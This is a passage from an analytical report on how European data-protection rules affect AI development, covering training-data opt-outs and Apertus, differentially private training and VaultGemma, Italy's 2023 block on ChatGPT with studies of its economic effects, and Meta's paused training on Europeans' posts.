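Fan and colleagues removed 1,158 news publishers altogether, a further 4% of the tokens, and the average score hardly changed, at 42.6%. One reason is that other sites republish news. Removing the opted-out pages reduced the share of documents containing a long passage identical to one from the *New York Times* only from 0.354% to 0.267%. These copies limit how much performance a model loses when pages are left out, but they also weaken the protection. A person who persuades one site to block crawlers may still appear in the training data through copies elsewhere.

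Opt-outs mostly protect publishers, not the people their pages describe. A newspaper that opts out removes articles about thousands of people from the training data, while the blog of someone who has never heard of robots.txt stays in. In FineWeb-Edu, the share of personal blogs rose after the researchers applied the opt-outs.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a model would lose if its developer had to remove personal data. Almost every kind of page contains such data, and the GDPR's definition covers public figures as well as private citizens. A model trained without any of it would lack basic facts, such as who governs France. The GDPR doesn't require developers to remove all personal data, since a company can rely on legitimate interest to process it, but a rule that did would probably degrade a model far more than the opt-outs.

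### Apertus

The Swiss model Apertus was trained under the same restriction at nearly fifty times the size. Two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to web pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

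The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, except in mathematics and code, where the filter would have made too many mistakes. Other personal data stayed in. If a page named a teacher in Bern, mentioned that she has diabetes and gave her email address, the filter would remove only the email address, although her name, job, town and illness are also personal data under the GDPR. Because most personal data remained, we can't tell from Apertus what a model loses when it is trained without it.

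A more interesting safeguard is the *goldfish loss*, which makes a model skip a scattered selection of tokens when learning from a text, so it never practises reproducing a whole passage exactly. For Apertus, this meant skipping about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or 2%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that it strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times. The method doesn't stop a model from learning a fact about someone and repeating it in other words.

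In the team's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on general language understanding (67.5% against 67.3%) but scored well below it on factual knowledge (58.9% against 66.7%). Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*.

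The successor, Apertus 1.5, makes it unlikely that the data rules account for those two years. It was released on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). The team continued training the existing models under the same rules and added images and sound. The table gives average scores before any training as a chatbot, taken from *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). OLMo 3 is an American model whose developers publish their training data, and Qwen3.5 is a Chinese model whose developers don't.

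| Average score, % | Apertus 1.0 (70 billion) | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion) | OLMo 3 (32 billion) | Qwen3.5 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 68.1 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 44.4 | 47.3 | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 42.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual tasks | 52.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

Apertus gained almost 16 points in reasoning, mathematics and code without looser data rules. The main reason is probably the mix of training text. Mathematics and code contain little personal data, and their share of the text rose from about 15% in the early stages of the new training to about 41% in the last of the three main stages.

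Qwen3.5 remains far ahead with fewer than half the parameters, and better data may be part of the explanation. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of data. The Swiss team trained the larger model on only half the planned tokens to save computing power for its next project. It also excluded more data than a privacy law would, including anything that isn't openly available to everyone and anything under a licence that forbids commercial use. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built one of its own models on Apertus, told Swissinfo that full openness rules out some data, which affects performance. That effect is due more to openness and copyright than to privacy.

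Imanol Schlag, one of the project's heads, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus isn't meant to compete with private companies' frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Apertus does well at the smaller size, where its competitors have less funding. Xu and colleagues report that the finished 8-billion-parameter version follows instructions better than every similar model they compared it with, including Qwen3.5.

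For one large collection of web pages with pictures, the amount of data lost depended heavily on the default rule. Dropping the pages known to have opted out removed about 2% of the collection, and the team chose this option. Keeping only pages from sites whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have removed about 96%. A law that required people's consent in advance would be closer to the stricter rule. Fan and colleagues found almost no loss when 8% of the data was removed, but that finding doesn't show what removing 96% would do.

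### Training with a mathematical guarantee

A filter protects people only if it recognises their data. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting the influence of every passage, whatever it contains. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training method A is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's contribution, and for any set O of possible resulting models,

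Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Adding or removing one person's text can't make any outcome much more likely. A smaller privacy budget, ε (epsilon), means a stricter guarantee, and δ (delta) is, loosely, the probability that the guarantee fails.

If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so one contribution can make an outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from that tiny failure probability. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain letter was in the training data can't reasonably raise that estimate above about 7%, however closely they study the model. Someone who starts at 50% could reach 88%. The guarantee therefore protects less well against someone who already has good reason for suspicion than against someone making a wild guess.

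The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, an algorithm that repeats the following steps many thousands of times.

1. Draw a random batch of examples from the training data.
2. For each example separately, compute its *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to predict that example better.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that is longer than a fixed limit, such as 1, so that no example can pull the model too hard.
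4. Average the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the average, and adjust the parameters by the result.

A separate program, the privacy accountant, tracks how much of the budget these steps use. Before training, the developer uses it to choose a noise level that will keep the total within the budget through the last step.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and a batch of two examples gives gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping to length 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5, so it stays the same. Their average is (0.45, 0.2). Without clipping it would have been (1.65, 1.8), almost all of it from the first example. If the added noise is (0.1, −0.3), the model adjusts by (0.55, −0.1), so its second parameter moves the wrong way.

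Errors from the added noise shrink when the batch is large, because the noise needed to hide one example grows much more slowly than the batch. Differentially private training therefore uses very large batches, which take a lot of computing power.

### VaultGemma

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the beginning. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. The table compares the model with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size without the guarantee, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

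| Score, % | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that VaultGemma performs at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. Some of its gap with Gemma 3 comes from improvements unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the data and much of the design of the previous Gemma generation.

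In return, the model doesn't seem to recite its training data. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly exactly. They detected no memorisation, while every earlier and later Gemma model without the guarantee repeated some passages.

The guarantee covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a person may appear in hundreds of sequences. Google's data also included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Because the privacy budgets of the copies add together, the limit rises from 7.4 for one copy to about 55 for two and over a million for seven, which gives no practical protection. VaultGemma's guarantee is therefore strong for a private letter that appears once but weak for a rumour repeated on many websites.

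### Why the cost is so high

McKenna and colleagues worked out *scaling laws* for private training, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training and the amount of noise added. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise. For a given amount of computing power, the best private model was usually at most a tenth the size of the best ordinary one. This is probably partly because the algorithm adds noise to every parameter, so a larger model receives more noise in total.

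The researchers also found that extra computing power sometimes barely improves a model unless the developer also has more data or accepts a looser privacy guarantee. Buying more chips has been the most reliable way to build better models, so this limit would seriously handicap a company at the frontier.

Google used a revised version of these laws to plan VaultGemma and predicted its final error to within 1%. The plan called for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, or 53 trillion tokens. The data held only 13 trillion, so the model went through it about four times. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the same computing power could have taken an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters through the data once. The comparison with Gemma 3 holds model size constant, so it leaves out this extra computation.

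*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compared the factual accuracy of models trained with and without this noise. The models wrote Wikipedia articles from their titles, and another model checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and Gemma 3 scored 51.9%. Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, also scored well above it on both sets of topics. The outdated recipe therefore can't explain much of the difference, though Gemma 2's size may explain some of it.

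Ramesh and colleagues also taught a small model invented facts about imaginary places. Without differential privacy, the model could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 rounds of training. With a privacy budget of 13 or less, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each round, or 900 times in all. The result exaggerates the problem for large models, because a small data set has few other examples to mask each one. VaultGemma learned some trivia under a much stricter budget. But it makes sense that differential privacy would make rare facts harder to learn, since a method designed to hide anything that appears only once will hide the date of a minor battle as well as a person's diagnosis.

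Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of a privately trained model in September 2026, a year after its release. This suggests progress towards larger privately trained models has been slow.

### Why this is not the price of the GDPR

The GDPR requires neither differential privacy nor that a trained model be anonymous, and the European regulators' opinion on when a model counts as anonymous doesn't prescribe a training method. Companies offer models in Europe that they trained without differential privacy, and the Apertus team didn't use it either, though it designed its model with European data rules in mind. Differential privacy wouldn't be enough to satisfy the GDPR anyway, because a company needs a legal ground to collect and store personal data, whatever the finished model has memorized. The five-year gap between VaultGemma and its contemporaries therefore reflects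 the effect of a strong technical guarantee, and the effect of the law itself is likely to be much closer to the small losses that Fan and colleagues found.

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that EU rules wrongly treat releasing a trained model as if it were as risky as releasing its training data, which could push developers to adopt countermeasures they don't need. According to the paper, differential privacy can cut accuracy by ten percentage points or more when the privacy budget is strict enough to give meaningful protection.

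The main argument is that attacks on models rarely prove anything about a particular person. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's medical record was in the training data, and an attack shows that the data included a record with his age, job and postcode. Unless the data covered everyone in the area, the record could belong to someone else with the same details. If several such records exist with different illnesses, she still doesn't know which illness Neil has.

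This argument is convincing for a model that predicts, say, a diagnosis from a table of patient data, but less so for language models, which can repeat a passage containing a person's name. The earlier Gemma models did repeat some of their training text. A probable inference can also harm someone, for example if an insurer acts on it without proof. But Domingo-Ferrer is probably right that most models don't need a guarantee this strict, especially since less demanding methods such as the goldfish loss deal with word-for-word copying.

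A developer can also limit the loss of performance by training normally on public text and applying differential privacy only to the sensitive part, such as hospital notes. Ramesh and colleagues tried this with an older 6-billion-parameter model and Wikipedia articles that it had never seen. On AI topics, 32.9% of the original model's claims were correct. Ordinary training on the new articles raised this to 37.7%, but private training raised it to only 33.8% with a privacy budget of 16. With a budget of 8, the score was 31.6%, no better than before. Private training didn't damage what the model already knew, and the main drawback was that it learned little from the new data. Sinha and colleagues object that this approach gives a false sense of security, because the public text also contains personal details, which the model may already have memorised.

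Even so, these methods differ greatly in how much they set developers back, and that matters for safety rules. A rule that prescribes how developers must train a model could delay them by years, while one that excludes some data or requires a test after training leaves them free to build the model as they like.

### Larger models and other sources of data

Nobody has published a controlled test of either restriction on a frontier model. Fan and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion parameters because larger ones were too expensive for a university, and they leave open whether the gap grows with size. Apertus is much larger, but the team didn't train a second version with the excluded pages, so their effect is unknown. VaultGemma is small because the scaling laws imply that a much larger model would need more data or a looser privacy budget to be worth training.

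The gap could widen or narrow at larger scale. A bigger model can store more rare facts, so it loses more when medical or scientific sources are missing, as the result for the longer-trained model suggests. But the largest developers can buy licences for the most important publications, and they rely less on web text than they used to.

One alternative is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries a problem many times, the program marks each answer right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Xu and colleagues gave versions of Apertus 1.5 a pool of about 16,000 mathematics problems and had them make eight attempts at each of 64 problems per step, for 200 steps. This produced about 102,000 attempts as new training material, none of it about a real person. The finished 8-billion-parameter model can also reason at length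 before it answers, which improves its mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

Synthetic data can also replace recordings of people's voices, which are personal data when the speakers are identifiable. Xu and colleagues needed spoken conversations to teach Apertus 1.5 to respond to speech. They made most of their examples by using a text-to-speech program to turn the users' side of roughly 640,000 written conversations into audio.

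The Chinese company Alibaba made that program, and the team also used other developers' models to write descriptions of pictures. Those developers may have trained on data that the Swiss rules would have excluded. A developer that follows strict rules can therefore get some of the benefit of excluded data from developers that don't, so the rules hold it back less than they would if everyone had to follow them.

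Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It is harder to check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, and for tasks like that developers learn a lot from how people use their chatbots. McKenna and colleagues call user data "crucial" for improving language models because it is a better guide than web pages to what people want. It is also far more private than most web pages, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers. As developers come to depend less on the web, privacy law could affect them mainly through these conversations.

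*DP-RFT* (2026) proposes training a model under differential privacy to write synthetic text, which developers can then use instead of the private original to train other models. The privacy guarantee extends to those models because nothing computed from a differentially private model can reveal more about the original data than the model itself does. But any rare facts that the noise added for privacy kept the first model from learning will also be missing from the synthetic text.

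## Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

Rules on training can make a model worse, but a regulator can also block access to a model without changing it. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023, and economists have since used that period to estimate the effects of losing access to an AI system.

### The order and what OpenAI changed

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. On 30 March, the Garante's president issued an urgent order.

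*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's four findings. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal ground for using the data to train its algorithms. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI did not check users' ages, even though its own terms excluded children under 13.

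The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. This was not formally a ban on ChatGPT, but OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The model retained anything it had already learned about Italians.

The Garante's commissioners met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April. Six days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set nine conditions and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven. The table shows the main demands and OpenAI's responses, taken from the Garante's later decision to fine the company, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

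| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on personal data | Published a privacy policy on training and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Let people object to the use of their data | Added a form for Europeans to object or ask for erasure |
| Correct false information about people, or delete it if correction is impossible | Said it was still researching correction, and took requests by email or form |
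| Base training on users' data on consent or legitimate interest, not on a contract | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users keep their conversations out of training | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask users' ages before letting them back in | Asked for a date of birth or a confirmation of age, and for confirmation of a parent's consent from users aged 13 to 17 |
| Verify ages properly from September 2023 | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to check documents or estimate age from a photograph |
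| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | Gave a newspaper interview and bought newspaper space, which the Garante rejected because OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it |

The choice of legal ground for training on users' conversations mattered most for AI development. If the Garante had insisted on consent, OpenAI could have trained only on the conversations of users who agreed in advance. Legitimate interest lets it use all conversations except those of users who object. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model or remove the web pages the model had learned from. OpenAI reopened the service in Italy on 28 April.

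### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It announced the decision that December, along with an order for OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. This was the first GDPR fine over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 breach to it, giving people too little information, launching without age checks and not running the 2023 campaign. It also found that OpenAI couldn't show it had identified a legal ground before it started training. OpenAI's first draft of an impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The finding about training leaves open whether any legal ground could cover it.

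OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

The court based its decision on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no recognised European base when ChatGPT launched, so every national regulator could act. But on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base. The court ruled that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland.

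The Garante had argued that only jurisdiction over continuing violations moved to Ireland, and that it could still punish those OpenAI had completed before that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case follows a company to its new base unless a regulator has already reached a final decision. Other regulators had already passed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

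The judge therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes an analysis in which the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress this point. The ruling also does not affect the 2023 order. When the matter is urgent, the GDPR still lets a national regulator take provisional measures in a case that another country's regulator leads, so a similar block remains legally possible.

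### One country without ChatGPT

Italy's block came close to taking an AI tool away from a random group of firms, an experiment that economists would like to run but few firms would agree to. The block surprised nearly everyone, and the Garante imposed it for privacy reasons unrelated to the Italian economy. Users in France, Austria and Spain kept the service, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare them with Italians. Studies have used the block to examine programmers, share prices, financial analysts and, in Gu and Spann (2025), *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, the number of reviews that shoppers write.

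The experiment has some flaws. Good Friday fell on 7 April, one week into the block, so the developer studies had only a few normal working days to compare. Many Italians also got round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. If half of users did so, a true loss of 10% from going without ChatGPT would show up as only 5%.

Some alternatives also remained available in Italy, including GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. The developer study discussed below lists Google's Bard as another, but this seems to be a mistake, because Google didn't launch Bard in the EU until July 2023.

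### Software developers

The best-known study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), estimated that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block. It used public records for about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

The 50% figure refers only to publishing a *release*, a version of a program ready for others to download. On a given day, only about 2.4% of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one. The block reduced that by 1.2 percentage points in Italy. The sample had about 960 such developers there, so the fall amounts to about 12 fewer people publishing a release on each of two days. The margin of error is wide, from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%.

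Total activity on GitHub didn't fall, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation. There was no significant effect on anyone over the next three working days. Italians' Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day of the block, and use of the harder-to-detect version of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had lost time finding a way round the block and then gone back to work. This is plausible, but they didn't observe what any individual developer was doing.

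A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and no longer used releases as a main measure. They found no significant overall change in the likelihood that a developer produced something on a given day. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 4%, far less than 50%.

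The average combines different results for two groups. Less experienced developers became about 9% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but closed fewer "issues" (the bug reports and requests attached to a project), although this decline is only weakly significant.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code in early 2023 and beginners didn't notice. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Their measure of experience is crude. It depends only on whether someone opened a GitHub account before 2017, so a programmer with 20 years' experience who joined in 2018 counts as a beginner.

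*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, which is between the other two estimates. The three results depend so much on the sample and the measure that the only safe conclusion is that any effect on developers' output was small or brief. A similar block would probably reduce output more today, because AI does much more of a programmer's work than it did in 2023.

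### Share prices and financial analysts

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked at what investors thought of the block. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in the EU and in the United Kingdom. They then compared firms in industries such as information and professional services, where ChatGPT could do many of the tasks, with firms in other industries.

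During the block, these exposed firms did 4.7% better than others in the rest of Europe, but about 4% worse in Italy. The difference between these two gaps is 8.7%, which the paper reports as "about 9%". About half of it comes from exposed Italian firms missing the gain that similar firms made elsewhere in Europe. Small Italian firms and young Italian firms also lost ground, by about 7% for each group, which Bertomeu and colleagues take as a sign that cheap AI helps newcomers compete with established firms.

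Four weeks without a chatbot can't explain a 9% loss. A company valued at 20 times its yearly profit earns about 0.4% of its value in four weeks, so losing all of that profit would justify a fall in its share price of only about that much. Investors didn't know at first how long the block would last, which could explain a larger fall, but the shares should then have recovered when ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the following two months.

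The researchers suggest that the block damaged confidence in the future of AI-exposed firms in Italy. If so, the main cost came from the fear of further regulation. Something else may instead have hurt these firms that month. The estimates weight each firm by its market value, so bad news at a few large companies could have a big effect. The researchers did check that the same firms hadn't reacted badly to earlier bad news about Italy, the 2022 cut in the outlook for its credit rating, but this doesn't rule out news about individual companies.

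The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant reaction to the ban. Even so, one researcher's university announced the findings in *A cautionary tale* (WashU Olin, 2023), whose full title says that the ban hurt Italy's businesses and "economy". The study compared groups of listed companies and didn't find a loss for the economy.

The evidence on financial analysts is stronger because it compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, so anything that happened to the company affected both groups. During the block, the likelihood that the Italian group issued any forecast for a company in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to the foreign group. The number of forecasts fell only slightly, by about 7% of a standard deviation.

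The final version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is about analysts and investors, and its abstract doesn't mention the fall in exposed firms' value. Using software that detects AI-written text, it found that Italian analysts used AI less during the block. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause. Forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell a share widened, which usually means they were less sure what it was worth.

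Italy's block hurt people who relied on ChatGPT and couldn't get around it. It may have hurt analysts more than programmers because many employers forbid VPNs on work computers.

### Access and capability

All of these studies measured a loss of availability, one of the four outcomes that people mean by "slowing AI". During the block, Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, said he hoped ChatGPT would return soon because otherwise Italy would have "a gap compared to all other European countries". A long block might well have put Italian companies behind French ones in using AI. But it wouldn't have made OpenAI's models less capable, and Italy had no comparable model of its own that the block could have slowed.

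OpenAI offered the same models before and after the block, and people outside Italy used them throughout. The episode may have taken up some of its engineers' and lawyers' time, but no study has found that it delayed a later model. The opt-out could in principle leave OpenAI with fewer conversations to train on, but only to the extent that users fill in the form.

### What the stop order cost and achieved

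The order mostly hurt Italian users, who lost official access to ChatGPT for four weeks, but it benefited a much larger group because OpenAI offered its new objection and opt-out forms to users across Europe. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers these concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

The protections were modest. OpenAI told people how it used their data and gave them a form to refuse, but they couldn't be sure of getting ChatGPT's false statements about them corrected. The age check of April 2023 relied on users' honesty, so a ten-year-old could get in by entering a different birth year. Personal data stayed in the training set if people never learned of the form. The Garante wanted a media campaign to reach them but never got one it accepted.

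Still, the block achieved more in 29 days than the fine did in the 16 months before the court annulled it. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and had to meet the conditions to get them, but it could contest the fine in court while its service continued. A stop order gives a regulator this leverage only over a company willing to change its product to return. The Garante's later ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was still in force in 2026.

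The Garante also limited the disruption by setting conditions that OpenAI could meet in a few weeks without changing the model. If it had demanded a reliable way to correct every false statement about a person, ChatGPT might have stayed blocked for years, since OpenAI didn't know how to do that.

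## Meta's training on Europeans' posts and the plan to amend the GDPR

The Italian case left open whether a company may train AI on personal data without asking the people concerned. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised the question again in the spring of 2024, when it told European users that from 26 June it would train its AI models on their public posts, comments and captioned photos, including old ones. Meta relied on legitimate interest rather than consent as its legal basis, and anyone who objected had to fill in a form and give reasons.

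On 6 June noyb, an Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries. It objected that "AI technology" was too vague a purpose, since it could cover anything from a chatbot to targeted advertising, and that people couldn't have their data removed from a model once Meta had trained it.

Under the one-stop shop, Meta answers mainly to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which announced on 14 June that Meta had agreed to its request for a pause. The British regulator had asked for the same. The requests were gentler than the Garante's order against OpenAI because they were not formal prohibitions, though Meta could expect an order if it refused. Meta called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation".

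In September the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion that would apply across the EU. In the opinion, adopted on 17 December 2024, the Board explained how regulators should decide whether a developer can rely on legitimate interest, when a trained model counts as anonymous, and what follows if a company trained a model illegally. The Board didn't judge Meta's plan.

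### The legitimate-interest test

The Board accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI training if a company passes all three parts of a test. Even then, people keep a right to object.

The company needs a *purpose* that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The Board gave the example of developing a chatbot to assist users. Most developers can meet this requirement, although a company that only says it wants to "improve AI" may not.

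The training must also be *necessary*, meaning that the company couldn't reach its goal just as well in a way that intrudes less on people. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to understand Portuguese slang. It could use licensed novels and film subtitles, posts with the names removed, or posts by people who had consented. If one of these would work about as well, the company can't justify taking everyone's posts. noyb made this argument against Meta in 2025, saying that even if only a tenth of Meta's roughly 400 million European users consented, Meta would have plenty of text to learn European languages from.

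The last part is a *balance* between the company's interest and the rights of the people in the data. It depends heavily on what those people could reasonably expect. If Marta, a baker in Porto, posts publicly about her shop, she wants strangers to read the post. Training on it does her little harm, though she could hardly have expected it if she wrote the post in 2009. If a relative then comments that Marta's sister is being treated for depression, the comment reveals health information about someone who has no account and never sees Meta's notice. The balance favours the company much less for that comment than for the post, but the company has to strike it for hundreds of millions of people at once.

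A company can improve its position with safeguards the Board suggests, such as removing names, leaving time between collecting the data and training on it, and letting people object without giving a reason. The last safeguard goes beyond the GDPR's ordinary *right to object* in Article 21, which requires people to cite their particular situation and lets a company continue if it has compelling grounds. In either case, objecting is most effective before training starts, because afterwards the company can only leave a post out of its next model or filter the current model's answers.

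Legitimate interest also isn't enough to justify using the comment about the sister's depression, because the GDPR bans the use of health data unless one of a few exceptions applies. This ban is probably the hardest legal problem for developers, since any large collection of posts or web pages will contain such comments.

### When a trained model counts as personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Some developers, and Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, had argued that a language model contains no personal data because it is only a list of numbers. The Board disagreed and told regulators to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, whether through deliberate attacks or ordinary questions.

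The Board didn't say how small "insignificant" is. If a chatbot gave a billion answers a day and only one in ten million revealed the home address of someone in its training data, it would reveal 100 addresses a day.

The answer affects whether an illegally trained model can be used lawfully. If the model still contains personal data, using it may also be illegal, and a second company that deploys it is expected to check how the first one trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, its later use can be lawful. The Board also noted that regulators can order a company to delete a data set or, in serious cases, the model itself. Such an order would directly reduce what a developer's systems can do, whereas Italy's block on ChatGPT did not. No regulator issued such an order against Meta.

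### The restart and the Cologne ruling

In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train only on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. It notified users, simplified the objection form and promised to honour objections from 2024 as well. The Irish regulator said that Meta had adopted changes it had recommended, and asked for a report in October on the safeguards.

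A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May. The judges thought Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. They counted it in Meta's favour that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta removed names and contact details from the training data, and that users could object or make their posts private. They also rejected a claim that Meta was illegally combining data from Facebook and Instagram.

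Their treatment of sensitive data is less convincing. They accepted that the posts would include some, but held that the ban would apply to data about third parties only once that person asked Meta to remove it. Marta's sister would have to find out about a comment that mentioned her before the law protected her. The ruling was preliminary, so a court that heard the full case could decide differently. But it could not be appealed, and Hamburg's commissioner dropped an urgent procedure against Meta.

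### What the pause cost

The pause kept Meta from using one source of data for 11 months. In Britain, which has nearly the same law, Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead, only three months after the pause. This suggests that most of the delay in the EU came from the time regulators needed to agree on an answer, not from the GDPR's requirements. Users did gain a simpler objection form and a better notice in the meantime, but Meta didn't need 11 months to make those changes.

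Meta said that without local posts its models would understand European languages, humour and culture less well. That is plausible, especially for slang and for languages with little text on the web. Llama 4, released in April 2025, officially supported 12 languages, but the only EU languages among them were the six that Llama 3.1 already covered, which left out languages such as Polish, Dutch and Greek. The pause that began in June 2024 may have contributed, but Meta may also have considered those markets too small, and Llama 3.1 came out too soon after June 2024 for the pause to explain its choice of languages.

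No published test compares a Meta model trained with European posts to one trained without them, and there is no good evidence that the pause made Meta's models worse. The available evidence suggests that posts matter little. Meta said it used no data from its own users to train Llama 3, which was among the best openly available models when it was released in April 2024. Meta did train Llama 4 on public Facebook and Instagram posts from outside the EU, and the model disappointed many developers. Companies without a social network, such as OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, had built models as good or better. Apertus, whose developers also have no social network, did well on multilingual tests.

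A rough calculation also suggests that Europeans' posts would be a small share of Meta's training data. If 250 million Europeans had each written 2,000 words of public posts, at about 1.5 tokens per word, the total would be 750 billion tokens, or 5% of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. The opt-out experiments suggest that losing so small a share seldom matters unless the text contains something rare. It might matter for Estonian or Maltese, where a few million posts could be a large part of the available informal writing.

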